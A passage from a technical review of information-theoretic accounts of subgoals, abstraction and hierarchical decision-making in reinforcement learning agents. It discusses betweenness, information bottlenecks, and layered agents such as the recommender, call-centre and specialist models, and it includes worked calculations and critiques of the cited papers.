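In 100 tasks, each with a randomly chosen goal, they compared three agents: one that had only single moves, one that also had options leading to the subgoals they had chosen, and one whose options led to the same number of randomly chosen states. The options leading to the chosen subgoals greatly reduced the number of steps the agent needed while learning. The random options helped in some environments, but much less. The comparison with random options matters because any option can help an agent by carrying it further from where it started.

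### Other ways of finding subgoals

McGovern and Barto's method compares the agent's successful attempts at a task with its failed ones and needs no map of the environment. But Şimşek and Barto point out that the agent has to succeed at least once, and usually many more times, before such a method can begin. The method also misses any doorway not on the way to the current goal.

Graph partitioning divides the network of states into blocks that the agent rarely moves between. In *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005) built small networks, each from the agent's last 500 moves or fewer. In each network, they looked for the cut with the lowest estimated chance of being crossed in one step, summed over both directions. Since a short sample can suggest a division that isn't there, they accepted a state as a subgoal only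 if it had appeared in at least ten of these networks and had been at the edge of a good cut in about a quarter of them. In a world of two rooms, the method found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials. It was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to it in the other 16.

Şimşek and Barto later argued that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and that partitioning captures this only indirectly. They used a measure called betweenness:

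b(v) = Σ [σ_st(v)/σ_st] w_st

The sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t. σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight that can reflect the rewards. A subgoal is a state with higher betweenness than its neighbours. In a two-room world, this definition picked out the cells on either side of the doorway instead of the doorway itself. Every path through the doorway passes through both cells, and each cell also lies on some paths within its own room.

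Calculating betweenness exactly requires the whole network. Şimşek and Barto approximated it for a six-room world. They let the agent move at random for 40,000 steps, built a new network from every 1,000 steps, and kept the states that were repeatedly local peaks in betweenness.

Van Dijk's maps multiply goal information by how often an agent occupies each cell, and this weighting is closely related to betweenness. If w_st is the probability that a journey runs from s to t, then b(v) is the probability that the journey passes through v, for an agent that is equally likely to take any of the shortest paths. Some of the agreement between the two methods at doorways therefore comes from the weighting.

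The informational method needs more than any of these, because it requires a good policy for every goal and the probability of each goal. Şimşek and Barto criticise an earlier method by Stolle and Precup for requiring the agent to solve many tasks before it can identify a subgoal, and the same criticism applies here. Subgoals can hardly speed up the learning of tasks the agent has already mastered, though they may help with new goals in the same environment. Neural agents trained with goal bottlenecks, such as InfoBot, reduce the problem by estimating goal information while they learn.

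These methods all favour doorways, but they can favour different states elsewhere. Suppose a corridor three cells long joins two rooms of equal size, and all goals are inside the rooms. With equal weights, betweenness peaks at the middle cell of the corridor, which divides the other states most evenly. New goal information is zero in the corridor, because an agent that has entered it on a shortest path has nothing to decide until it leaves. New goal information can peak at a crossing in the middle of a room, but graph partitioning gives no reason to select that crossing, because the cells around it are all well connected to one another.

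Penalties for moving can create subgoals just as walls can. Şimşek and Barto built an open grid in which leaving some squares carried 100 times the penalty of leaving others, with gaps in the high-penalty region that served as doorways. Betweenness found the gaps. Two earlier methods, including the one based on local partitioning, found almost nothing, because the agent could move between any neighbouring squares. The informational method should also find the gaps, because it uses the agent's policy, and a good policy avoids the high-penalty squares.

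None of this settles how subgoals fit inside one another. *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*

A 2023 paper compares betweenness with a partitioning method that produces nested clusters, and finds that the two methods identify many of the same subgoals. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the states with the highest peaks in betweenness separate the largest clusters, and those with lower peaks separate smaller ones. Even in this puzzle, it is not clear how to turn the peaks into a hierarchy with several levels. Goal information has the same limitation, because ranking subgoals by their number of bits doesn't show which of them belong to the same larger task.

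Van Dijk and colleagues present their definition as more fundamental than the alternatives because it doesn't rely on a designer's assumptions about what a good subgoal looks like. It does avoid assumptions about the shape of the environment, but it doesn't specify how large a change in goal information has to be to count, and it depends heavily on the set of goals. An agent with a single goal has no goal information to load, so it has no subgoals, even if it passes through doorways. By contrast, the method of Şimşek and colleagues found the doorway in the two-room experiment, which had just one goal, in a corner of the far room.

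Which states count as subgoals also depends on what the modeller treats as a goal and what as part of the state. In a standard test problem, a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers the passenger to another. Şimşek and Barto treat the destination as part of the state, and betweenness gives sensible subgoals such as reaching the passenger. But this setup has only one goal, delivering passengers, so goal information is zero everywhere. If the modeller treats the destination as the goal instead, the taxi needs new goal information once the passenger is on board. The pick-up then becomes a subgoal, even though the taxi can drive the same routes under both descriptions.

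## How does limited capacity make an agent treat different things as the same?

Abstraction means treating different states or goals as the same when choosing what to do, as the bee does with the flowers in a patch. Genewein and Braun (2013) argue in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* that abstraction results from limited capacity, even though it can look like extra work because the agent has to compare many cases and strip away what is irrelevant. An agent that can adapt its behaviour only a little to each situation has to respond to many situations in nearly the same way. Limited computing power, too few observations or a noisy signal can all have this effect.

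### Recommending by category

The main example in the 2015 paper by Genewein and colleagues is a program that takes a customer's purchase as input and recommends one other item. The purchase is the state, W, and the recommendation is the action, A. The 13 possible purchases fall into four categories, which belong to two super-categories, electronics (computers and small appliances) and food (fruit and baking).

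For each purchase, recommending the exact item that goes with it, such as a laptop sleeve for a laptop or cheese for grapes, earns 3 units of utility. Recommending the best seller in the purchase's category earns 2.2, and recommending the best seller in its super-category earns 1.6. Any other recommendation earns nothing.

When β is close to zero, the program responds to every purchase in the same way. As β rises, it moves in jumps from broad categories to narrower ones and then to exact items. The entropy of its recommendations, H(A), stays flat over a range of β and then changes suddenly. Along each plateau, the program keeps using the same set of recommendations and only becomes more consistent about which one goes with which purchase. The set changes at each jump. Most plateaus correspond to a recognisable level of abstraction.

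(The paper also reports that the overall score, utility minus the information penalty, sometimes falls as β rises. At a true optimum it can't, because a higher β reduces the penalty on every policy and leaves the utilities alone. The dips may come from mixing bits with a β meant for nats, which would matter most where information use jumps.)

With β at 1.3, the program recommends the category's best seller after most purchases. It recommends exact items only after baking soda, baker's yeast and muffin cups, the last three purchases on the list. Solving the equations with natural logarithms gives the same policy and shows why these three are exceptions. Flour is an ideal recommendation for both yeast and muffin cups, so the program can treat them as a small category without losing any utility. Pancake mix goes equally well with the best sellers in fruit and in baking, so the program can group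 it with the fruit. Baking soda is then the only purchase left for the baking best seller, and recommending a best seller for a single purchase gives less utility than recommending the exact item and is no simpler.

The groupings of yeast with muffin cups and of pancake mix with the fruit came from the table of utilities, without anyone labelling them beforehand. The groups are soft at this value of β. After a laptop purchase, the program recommends the best-selling computer item about 83 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends something meant for another purchase.

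### When each level of abstraction pays

A simplified shop shows where the jumps come from. Suppose there are 12 equally likely purchases, grouped into four categories of three and also into two super-categories of six, and the program can only follow fixed rules. If it gives every customer the same answer, its best choice is the best seller of one super-category, which earns 1.6 half of the time.

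| Rule | Utility | Information | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for everything | 0.8 | 0 bits | below 1.25 |
| Best seller in the super-category | 1.6 | 1 bit | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| Best seller in the category | 2.2 | 2 bits | 1.67 to 1.98 |
| Exact item | 3.0 | 3.58 bits | above 1.98 |

Here β is in bits per unit of utility, so each bit carries a penalty of 1/β. A more specific rule is worth adopting when the utility it adds exceeds the penalty on the information it adds, which happens when β is greater than the extra information divided by the extra utility. Going from a single answer to super-categories adds 1 bit and 0.8 utility, so the threshold is 1.25. Going on to categories adds another bit and 0.6 utility, so the next threshold is 1.67. Going on to exact items adds a further 1.58 bits and 0.8 utility, so the last threshold is 1.98.

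The paper's β of 1.3 is about 1.88 when converted from nats to bits, which is in the range where category answers are best. This agrees with the policy Genewein and colleagues found, although their shop is slightly lopsided and their program can choose at random.

In the simplified shop, allowing random choice lowers the β thresholds for switching to categories and to exact items to about 1.40 and 1.92, respectively. Both switches remain sudden. The first threshold, for super-categories, disappears because a program that can randomise doesn't have to either ignore the super-category or always respect it. It favours the right super-category slightly for any β above zero, and more strongly as β rises.

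### What the table of utilities already contained

The shop's designers had to decide whether category best sellers exist, which purchases they suit and how much they earn. In the simplified version, each of these can be changed in turn.

If we remove the category and super-category best sellers, so that only exact items earn anything, limited capacity no longer produces categories. With β at 1.88, the program recommends the right item 82 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other eleven. After someone buys a laptop, it is as likely to recommend cheese as a monitor cable. Lowering β makes the program less accurate but never makes it group purchases.

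If we keep the best sellers but shuffle which purchases go with each one, the program groups the purchases according to the shuffle. A category of laptops, grapes and toothbrushes would appear at the same value of β as a category of computers if one recommendation earned 2.2 for each of the three.

The levels the program uses also depend on the values. If a category best seller earned 2.1 instead of 2.2, the program would never use categories. It would switch directly from super-categories to exact items, at a β of about 1.85 with fixed rules.

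In this model, the utilities determine which groupings are available, and the information penalty selects among them. The penalty is still necessary because, with β high enough, the program would recommend the exact item every time. Genewein and colleagues describe the abstractions as "shaped by the utility function", and their main prediction is that the concepts an agent forms should depend heavily on the utility of its actions in its environment. They contrast this with grouping things by how similar they look, or by running a clustering method afterwards.

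A similar result in philosophy applies to categories in general. In *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, Martínez treats categorising as a trade-off between transmitting information about things faithfully and using few resources to do so. Several familiar kinds of concept emerge from this trade-off, including ones built around a typical example and ones built from remembered cases, but only under certain constraints on how the examples are distributed and how faithfulness is measured.

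### Perceiving only what the agent can act on

The shop's program sees each purchase perfectly and saves information only when it acts. In a second model, Genewein and colleagues put a stage of perception between the state and the action. The agent forms a percept, X, and acts on that alone. Each stage has its own trade-off parameter:

maximise E[U] − I(W;X)/β₁ − I(X;A)/β₂

The best way to act on a percept has the familiar form:

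p(a|x) = p(a) exp(β₂ Σ_w p(w|x) U(w,a)) / Z(x)

The agent doesn't know the state, so it averages the utility of each action over the states that the percept might indicate. The probabilities p(w|x) come from Bayes' rule. The best way to perceive has the same form again:

p(x|w) = p(x) exp(β₁ F(w,x)) / Z(w)

F(w,x) = Σ_a p(a|x) U(w,a) − D(p(a|x)‖p(a))/β₂

F takes the place of utility. It is the agent's expected utility in state w if it perceives x and acts accordingly, minus the penalty for adapting its action to x. A good percept therefore leads to a suitable action without much adaptation, and accuracy about the state has no value of its own. As before, p(x) and p(a) are averages of the resulting behaviour, and the researchers solve the equations by the same kind of alternation.

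In the example, an animal meets other animals of nine sizes. Sizes 2, 3 and 4 are insects, sizes 6, 7 and 8 are rodents, and sizes 10, 11 and 12 are large cats. The animal should hunt insects and rodents and flee from cats. It can hunt by ambush, which works equally well on insects and rodents, or by sneaking up, which works better on insects because they hear poorly. For each insect, it also has a special way of sneaking up that works better on that insect and worse on the others. For each rodent, it has a special ambush that is no better than the ordinary one.

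A sensor built by hand for comparison reports an animal's size with some random error. The three settings differ in how much capacity the agent has at each stage.

| Setting | β₁ | β₂ | What the percepts distinguish | Compared with the size sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample capacity at both stages | 8 | 10 | Each insect, rodents, cats | Same perceptual information, higher utility |
| Little capacity for action | 8 | 1 | Prey and predators | Same utility, less perceptual information |
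| Little capacity for perception | 1 | 10 | Prey and predators | Same perceptual information, higher utility |

With ample capacity, the agent uses about 2 bits to perceive. If all nine sizes are equally likely, telling the five groups apart takes 2.11 bits, whereas identifying every size would take 3.17. The agent earns the highest utility possible in this environment without distinguishing sizes within a group.

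When the agent has little capacity for action, it hunts insects and rodents the same way. It then also stops perceiving the difference between them, even though its capacity for perception hasn't changed. The size sensor still reports sizes that no longer affect what the agent does. When perception is limited instead, the agent keeps the distinction that matters most, between animals to hunt and animals to flee. With the same amount of information, the size sensor sometimes confuses a rodent with a cat.

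The agent treats different animals as the same for two reasons, and only one depends on limited capacity. Fleeing is the best response to all three cats, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart, even with ample capacity. Treating the insects as the same means giving up the special hunting methods, so the agent does that only when capacity is scarce.

The comparison with the size sensor is also somewhat unfair. The equations for the best percepts contain only utilities, not sizes. If an animal of size 3 and one of size 11 both called for fleeing, the agent could merge them as easily as it merges sizes 10 and 11. A physical sense organ is more restricted, because it tends to confuse things that produce similar signals. An eye or an ear may therefore be unable to produce the percepts that the model identifies as most useful for a given number of bits.

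Genewein and colleagues had no proof that their procedure finds the best solution to these equations, and its results sometimes depended on the starting guess. When the penalty for processing information was small, the procedure did much better starting from a nearly separate percept for each state than from a random guess.

### Grouping goals by room

Van Dijk looked for the same effect in goals. The agent in the building of several rooms has a complete description of its goal, but has to squeeze it into a summary, K, that can take only a few values. The information bottleneck is a method for finding such a summary. It compresses one variable while keeping as much as possible of the information it provides about another. Here the problem is:

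minimise I(G;K), while keeping I(K;A|W) at or above a chosen level

The summary should contain little information about the goal overall, but that little should help to determine the agent's next move. The solution assigns goals to values of K by comparing behaviour:

p(k|g) ∝ p(k) exp(−β Σ_w p(w) D(p(a|w,g)‖p(a|w,k)))

Two goals get the same value of K if they call for similar moves from most places in the building. (In this formula β is the weight on information about the move, since utility doesn't appear. The thesis omits −β, and without it each goal would join the groups whose behaviour fits it worst.)

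In a six-room world, van Dijk required the summary to keep as much information about the move as possible. Every goal then belonged to exactly one group, each group was a connected region, and the borders between regions tended to fall at the doorways. This makes sense because an agent needs to know a goal's position within a room only once it reaches that room.

The modeller still has to choose how many groups to allow. To compare the choices, van Dijk divided the goal information in the summary, I(G;K), by the most a summary with |K| values can hold, log₂|K|. In worlds with four, six and nine rooms, this ratio was highest with one group per room. In an asymmetric world with six rooms, it was highest with seven groups, because the method had split the large north-eastern room in two.

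The seventh group shows that when every goal belongs to exactly one group, the ratio measures how equal the groups are in size. I(G;K) is then the entropy of the groups, so the ratio is highest when they are equal. In a building with one large room and two rooms half its size, one group per room gives 1.5 bits out of a possible 1.58, or 95 per cent. Splitting the large room in half gives four equal groups and a perfect score, as would dividing an open hall into four equal stripes.

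So the match between the number of groups and the number of rooms in the regular worlds is weak evidence that the method can count rooms. The positions of the borders are better evidence, because the bottleneck sets them without the room locations as input, although it gets this information indirectly from a policy that already goes through the doors.

### Regions that ignore the walls

Goal information also helps an agent interpret its position. Someone on the third floor can't tell whether to take the stairs up or down without some idea of which floor they are going to. Van Dijk therefore tried a second bottleneck, which keeps the goal information that makes the agent's position most useful for choosing a move. It has to keep I(W;A|K) high instead of I(K;A|W).

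The two requirements are closely related:

I(W;A|K) = I(W;A) + I(K;A|W) − I(K;A)

I(W;A) doesn't depend on the summary, so the second bottleneck differs from the first only in that it doesn't reward I(K;A). This term measures how much someone who doesn't know where the agent is can learn about its move from the summary.

This small change produced quite different groups. In a nine-room world, the regions crossed the walls between rooms. They were spread roughly evenly around the middle of the building, and when there were enough of them, small ones marked the centre. Van Dijk interprets them as a global frame of reference, something like compass bearings, that lets the agent work out roughly where its goal lies relative to its own position.

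That reading fits the maps, though it is based on how they look. Van Dijk also points out that the regions depend on which moves the agent can make. "The goal is in the north-east" is a useful summary for an agent that can go north or east. An agent with other actions would probably form other regions, and one whose actions had different effects in different places might find no useful summary.

So with the same building and the same goals, the agent groups the goals by room under one requirement and by bearing under another. The limit makes the agent group its goals, but the layout, the available moves and the choice of what the summary must preserve determine which groups it forms. "Solely" is therefore too strong when van Dijk writes, in the discussion of these results, that the effects "arise solely as direct results from considering informationally bounded cognition".

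### Categories of places

An agent can group locations into rooms even when it has no goals. In *Space Emerges from What We Know* (2020), Catenacci Volpi and Polani consider an agent that only has to keep track of where it is, using as little information as possible. It represents each location by some location on the map, and its error is the distance between the two. The method finds the representation that uses the fewest bits for a given average error.

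Specifying an exact location in an open room of 10 by 10 cells takes 6.64 bits. With almost no information, the agent's best guess is one of the four central cells, which is wrong by 5 steps on average. With 0.79 bits, its guesses spread out and the average error falls to 3.3 steps.

The researchers then divided the same space into four rooms and measured distance along paths around the walls. With almost no information, the codes now lay at the doors, which best represent the whole space because they are nearest to everywhere else. At 0.83 bits, the codes moved to the centres of the rooms, where each best represents its own room.

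Catenacci Volpi and Polani obtained categories by using an information bottleneck to group locations with similar codes. In a larger world with four unequal rooms and four groups, each group matched a room, and cells near a door belonged partly to the groups on both sides. In a building of ten floors joined by a lift, each floor formed its own group, and the lift and the area around its entrances formed another. In a world of 16 rooms, with only two, four or eight groups allowed, the method joined neighbouring rooms into larger blocks.

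These results depend on two settings, the precision of the codes and how much of their information the groups must preserve. The researchers chose these settings for the larger buildings, aiming for groups that matched the layout. With other settings in the four-room world, one group covered two rooms, crossing the wall between them, and another room was split.

The rooms did not appear as units partly because the agent's codes were too precise. When nearly every cell has its own code, two cells at opposite ends of a room have codes no more alike than those of two cells in different rooms. A room appears as a unit only when the agent is somewhat unsure of its location.

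The distances are the modeller's main input. Catenacci Volpi and Polani say that the regions are coherent only because of the distance measure, and that without it the bottleneck would group unrelated locations together. They also accept that much of this could be viewed as ordinary clustering by walking distance, described in the language of information theory.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani find that language useful because it connects coarse descriptions with fine ones. An agent that has learned a rough map may later need a better one, and it would save effort if it could add detail to the old map instead of starting again. They tested this in the open room by starting with a map of 0.40 bits and adding 4.24 bits. The average error was 0.470 steps, compared with 0.451 for a map made at the full 4.64 bits at once. Working in stages lost little accuracy here because the first map was very rough.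 It lost more when the agent added a little detail to a map that was already fairly precise. Under the right conditions, then, an agent can build up levels of description one at a time and keep the earlier ones.

### Choosing between a coarse and a fine map

Robotics researchers have used the same trade-off to decide how detailed a robot's planning map should be. *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (2025) describes earlier results from this line of work, in which an agent with a smaller capacity has to determine its own state less exactly.

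Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, simulated an agent on a 4 by 4 grid with obstacles, a start and a goal. They added a coarse grid of four cells, each covering a block of four fine ones. The agent could plan on either grid and had actions for switching between them. Each move carried a penalty of 0.55 on the fine grid and 0.15 on the coarse one. The penalty was about 2 for switching to the coarse grid, 1 for switching back and 10 for hitting an obstacle. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

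An agent with unlimited capacity stayed on the fine grid and had an expected value of −4.22. As β fell, the agent's choices depended less on which cell it was in, and at the lowest values of β it began to plan on the coarse grid. With β at 0.05, its expected value was −10.5.

The researchers also compared an agent whose default behaviour was fixed with one that adjusted its default to match its own average behaviour, as in the shop. The adjusted default included a correction that ruled out moves into walls and obstacles.

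| β | Adjusted default | Fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −10.5 | −11 |
| 0.5 | −4.33 | −7.39 |
| 5 | −4.27 | −4.35 |
| 100 | −4.22 | −4.22 |

The adjusted default made the most difference at a β of 0.5, where the agent came within about 3 per cent of the best possible value. This agent also chose the same action in many different cells. An agent with a good default can treat many states alike and lose little value, because it doesn't have to use information to correct a poor one.

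Larsson and colleagues say that the abstractions in their method arise from the agent's limited resources, whereas in earlier planners a designer imposed them. This is true of the repeated actions and the decision to change levels, but the method's designers chose the coarse cells. They divided the map into quarters and set the cost of moving on each level and of switching between levels. The information penalty determined only when the agent would use the coarse map.

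## When does splitting a decision into layers save information?

A layered agent decides in stages, as when a bee chooses a patch before it looks for a flower. For a single decision, splitting the choice this way never reduces the total information the agent needs, even though the coarse choice leaves fewer options for the fine one.

Let O be the coarse choice that comes before the action. The agent uses I(W;O) bits about its state to make it, and a further I(W;A|O) bits to choose the action once O is settled. Together these are the information that O and A jointly contain about the state, and the chain rule lets us count that total in either order:

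I(W;O) + I(W;A|O) = I(W;A,O) = I(W;A) + I(W;O|A)

The last term can't be negative, so the total is at least I(W;A). A flat agent, which chooses its action in a single step, could follow the same overall policy using only I(W;A), so layering never lowers the total.

Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Hierarchical Behaviours*, gave this argument and checked it by simulation. They used an evolutionary search, breeding and mutating policies, to find the layered policy that reached the goal by shortest paths using the least information. When they penalised only the total information, the search produced a policy with no information in O and all of it in the choice of action.

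Layering doesn't have to raise the total either. The extra term I(W;O|A) is also zero when the action determines the coarse choice. Suppose an agent is in one of four equally likely cells, and each requires a move in a different compass direction. A flat agent needs 2 bits. A layered agent can use 1 bit to choose between the north-south and east-west axes and 1 bit to choose which way to go along that axis. The total is still 2 bits, but no stage has to handle more than one, which matters only if something limits the stages separately.

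### A limit on each layer

In the grid world that van Dijk used to study layers, each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal, and a flat agent needs 1.39 bits per move to behave optimally. Van Dijk then added a coarse choice with two possible values and limited the information available for choosing the action:

minimise I(W;A,O), while keeping I(W;A|O) at or below C

The overall policy stays fixed, and O does not influence the action directly. It only provides information about which action is likely. Under those assumptions,

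I(W;A|O) = I(W;A) − I(O;A)

The action stage saves exactly as many bits as the coarse choice O provides about the action. The problem is then an information bottleneck, and its solution gives two cells the same value of O when the agent should make similar moves in both.

With the load balanced, each layer needed 0.82 bits, 41 per cent less than the flat agent. Together they needed 1.64 bits, 18 per cent more than the flat agent. The coarse layer separated east from west, with one value of O for cells where the agent should move east and the other for cells where it should move west. In cells where only north or south would do, the agent picked a value of O at random, and the other layer used its share of the information to tell north from south.

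Making the coarse choice took 0.82 bits but saved only 0.57 bits at the action stage. Van Dijk remarks that an information bottleneck often takes in much more information than it passes on. In this model, much depends on the rule that O can't influence the action. Suppose there are three equally likely cells, and the agent should go north in the first, east in the second, and either way in the third. A flat agent that tosses a coin in the third cell uses 0.67 bits. Now let O take one value in the first cell, the other in the second, and a value chosen by coin toss in the third. If the agent tosses a separate coin for its action in the third cell, O often doesn't match the action, and the total rises to 0.98 bits. If the action follows O instead, the total stays at 0.67 bits.

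The same remedy works in the larger grid. The agent could keep its overall policy, use O to select a group of moves, and then choose a move from that group, and the total would remain 1.39 bits. The limit on each layer gives the agent a reason to split the decision, but the extra quarter of a bit comes from how van Dijk connected the layers.

The earlier experiment did let O influence the action, but its result is harder to interpret. In a world where a flat agent needed 1.27 bits, van Dijk and colleagues reported a layered policy that used 0.83 bits for the coarse choice and 0.98 for the action. Their penalty was the total information plus the larger of the two amounts. This gives 2.78 for the layered policy and 2.54 for the flat one, so the penalty favours the flat policy. Either the evolutionary search got stuck at a worse policy or the published formula isn't the one they used. The experiment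 still shows that an agent can behave optimally when each choice uses less information than the flat agent needed, but it doesn't show that this penalty favours layers.

### Keeping the coarse choice for another step

The proof covers one decision at a time. If the agent remembers O, it can use the same information again for its next move, A′. Under the assumptions of the thesis, and if a flat agent would need equal amounts at both steps, keeping O for two moves lowers the total when

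I(W;O) < I(O;A) + I(O;A′)

Splitting a decision into layers saves information when the information the coarse choice gives about each of the two moves adds up to more than the information needed to make that choice. For example, an agent in a corridor, several steps from its goal, uses 1 bit to choose east or west, and that choice determines both moves.

Van Dijk and colleagues tested this in a small two-room world. The agent made a coarse choice and kept it for two moves.

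| Information needed | Flat agent | Coarse choice kept for two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse choice | none | 0.62 bits |
| First move | 1.03 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Second move | 1.03 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Average per move | 1.03 bits | 0.97 bits |

Both the average and the largest single part fell by about 6 per cent. However, the agent makes its coarse choice and its first move in the same time step, which then requires 1.59 bits. The arrangement helps an agent whose limits apply to each unit or to its long-run average use, but it would not help one that is limited in how much information it can take in at any moment.

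In the thesis, van Dijk repeated the experiment in the larger grid and allowed O four values. The best coarse choice now groups cells that call for similar moves both at once and one step later:

p(o|w) ∝ p(o) exp(−β₁D(p(a|w)‖p(a|o)) − β₂D(p(a′|w)‖p(a′|o)))

Here β₁ and β₂ weight what O reveals about the present move and the next. (The thesis prints a version whose right-hand side doesn't depend on the state, which would make O useless.)

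As O took in more information, both moves needed less. At first the savings only balanced what O used. Once O took in more than about 1 bit, the average information per move began to fall, and for a range of settings both the average and every part were below the flat agent's 1.39 bits. Van Dijk calls this a "free lunch", but adds that the saving is "arguably not significantly" different from zero. At the setting that minimized the largest part, the average was about the same as the flat agent's, so the agent processed information in smaller parts without saving any overall.

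The difference is small enough that the baseline matters. Van Dijk again assumed that the agent was equally likely to be in any cell when it made its coarse choice. This is no longer true after one move, so the second move needed a different amount of information from the first even when O was empty. A system with an empty O therefore had a higher average than the flat agent, although the two should have matched. Van Dijk acknowledges the mismatch and notes that some researchers reject mutual information as a measure of processing whenever the modeller can choose the distribution of inputs freely. The layered system also used a different base policy, which suits an agent with a memory and needs about 1.41 bits per move without one. Both differences raise the layered system's baseline, so the true saving may be somewhat larger than the comparison with 1.39 bits suggests.

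The search algorithm also failed to find any valid solutions in 100 rounds when the weight on informativeness exceeded a certain value, and the curves were uneven near that value.

The overall saving comes from memory, since consecutive moves depend on much of the same information. Remembering past actions lowers the average amount of information the agent needs even without layers, though it needs more before it has anything to remember. Layers divide the remaining work into smaller parts. Van Dijk also assumes that the action stage can read O without using any capacity. If that capacity were counted, it could easily outweigh a saving of a few hundredths of a bit.

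### Choosing a specialist first

In a hospital, a general practitioner decides which specialist a patient should see, and the specialist works out the exact treatment. Genewein and colleagues build a model of this kind, which they call a parallel hierarchy. O is now the choice of specialist. Each specialist has a default distribution over actions, p(a|o), and adapts it to the case at hand. The two stages have separate trade-off parameters:

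maximise E[U] − I(W;O)/β₁ − I(W;A|O)/β₃

A specialist adapts in the familiar way:

p(a|w,o) = p(a|o) exp(β₃U(w,a)) / Z(w,o)

The selector's rule has the same form, with F in place of utility:

p(o|w) = p(o) exp(β₁F(w,o)) / Z(w)

F(w,o) = Σ_a p(a|w,o) U(w,a) − D(p(a|w,o)‖p(a|o))/β₃

As in the perception model, F is expected utility minus the penalty for adapting, so the selector favours a specialist whose default treatments already suit the patient. Each specialist's defaults are averages over the cases that specialist receives. A specialist who sees mostly heart patients therefore develops heart treatments as defaults, which makes that specialist a better choice for heart patients.

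Genewein and colleagues use an example with one heart disease and two lung diseases, each with two types. A treatment for the exact type works best, and a general treatment for the disease works less well. They allowed three specialists and set both β₁ and β₃ low, so that the system couldn't identify every type.

When all six types were equally common, the selector sent the heart disease to one specialist and each lung disease to its own specialist. The lung specialists always gave the general treatment and used no further information. The general heart treatment was less effective than the lung ones, so the heart specialist used the whole remaining budget to tell the two heart types apart.

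The researchers then made heart disease more common. The selector now separated the two types of heart disease itself and sent all lung patients to the third specialist, who used the remaining budget to tell one lung disease from the other. The diseases, treatments and number of specialists were the same, but the new disease frequencies changed which decisions the selector made and which the specialists made.

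### When the hierarchy collapses

A parallel hierarchy forms only under fairly narrow conditions: the selector must have a lower penalty per bit than the specialists, and there must be too few specialists for the selector to settle every treatment itself. The inequality at the start of this section requires the two stages together to process at least I(W;A) bits for any given behaviour. If the selector has the higher penalty, the best solution moves all the processing to the specialists. The selector then ignores the patient, and a single specialist could do everything. If the selector has the lower penalty, the best solution moves all the processing to the selector, which picks a specialist with only one treatment to give. That requires a specialist for every treatment in use, so when there are fewer, some of the processing is left to the specialists.

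Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with the six diseases and a larger budget. A flat decision-maker with β at 10 bits per unit of utility gives every patient the best treatment, which takes 2.6 bits. Suppose that other units have a lower penalty, with β at 15 bits per unit of utility, but that none can handle more than 1.58 bits. A selector can use 1.58 bits to choose among three specialists, and the specialist can use 1 bit to choose between two treatments. Utility stays the same, the total is still 2.6 bits, and the penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.17. When they allowed six specialists instead of three, the selector made the whole decision.

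The whole improvement comes from the lower penalty, which the example assumes. One large unit with the same penalty per bit would do equally well. The hierarchy lets small, efficient units handle a decision that is too big for any one of them. The researchers set β₁ at 15 and β₃ at 14.999 because with equal values the division of labour would tie with a flat solution.

They find it plausible that efficient hardware is scarce, since it tends to be expensive to build, but leave open whether hierarchies always depend on such conditions. They suggest a hierarchy might also help when the environment changes, because its more abstract levels may need little adjustment, or when knowledge at those levels carries over to new tasks. Neither benefit appears in a model with one fixed task.

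The parallel model also puts no penalty on switching from one specialist's defaults to another's. A more general version adds such a penalty, I(O;A)/β₂, which could represent loading a new set of parameters from memory. This version reduces to the parallel model when β₂ is infinite, and to the previous section's chain of perception and action when β₃ goes to zero.

If all three parameters are equal, the coarse choice only adds to the penalty, because I(O;A) + I(W;A|O) is at least I(W;A) even without counting the information the selector uses. For an agent that always gives the best treatment, using specialists lowers the penalty only if 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ is less than 1/β₃. That is, the combined penalty per bit for choosing a specialist and loading its defaults must be smaller than the penalty per bit for one unit working from the general defaults. With β₁ and β₂ both at 15 and β₃ at 10, the hierarchy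 would raise the penalty, because 2/15 is greater than 1/10.

As with the perception model, there is no proof that the procedure for computing solutions finds the best solution. Genewein and colleagues report that when β₃ was slightly larger than β₁, the procedure sometimes converged on a solution that used both stages, although the best solution would have left everything to the specialists. A simulation can therefore produce a hierarchy even when the best solution is not hierarchical.

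### Why direct access to the state matters

The specialist in the parallel model can examine the patient, whereas in the chain of perception and action, the stage that chooses the action receives only the percept. Every stage of such a chain must carry at least I(W;A) bits, so adding stages never reduces the capacity each one needs.

*The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) gives a simple case where a chain does worse still. The input has two independent parts. The first layer has to preserve information about one part, and the next layer, which works from the first layer's output, has to preserve information about the other. The shortest description that meets the first layer's requirement contains nothing about the second part. The first layer must therefore pass on extra information for the next layer, so the two layers can't both compress as much as they could alone.

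Braun's group later extended the model to systems of up to ten units in up to three stages, each with its own limit in bits. An earlier unit can either supply a later unit's input or select which unit, with which defaults, will handle the case.

The main example is a call centre that handles 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subtopics of four kinds. The exact answer to a call earns 1, another answer from the same subtopic earns 0.85, another from the same topic earns 0.7, and any other answer earns 0. A single unit would need 4.6 bits to answer every call perfectly.

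One arrangement has a receptionist who passes each call to one of three managers, who then passes it to one of six operators. With 1.6 bits for the receptionist and 0.1 for everyone else, the receptionist learned to sort calls by topic, and each operator came to specialise in the four answers of one subtopic. This worked better than an arrangement in which two units listened to the call separately and jointly selected one of eight operators. The second arrangement did better when the receptionist had 1 bit and the next unit 0.5. Telling three topics apart takes 1.58 bits, so the receptionist could no longer do it alone and it was better for two units to share the sorting.

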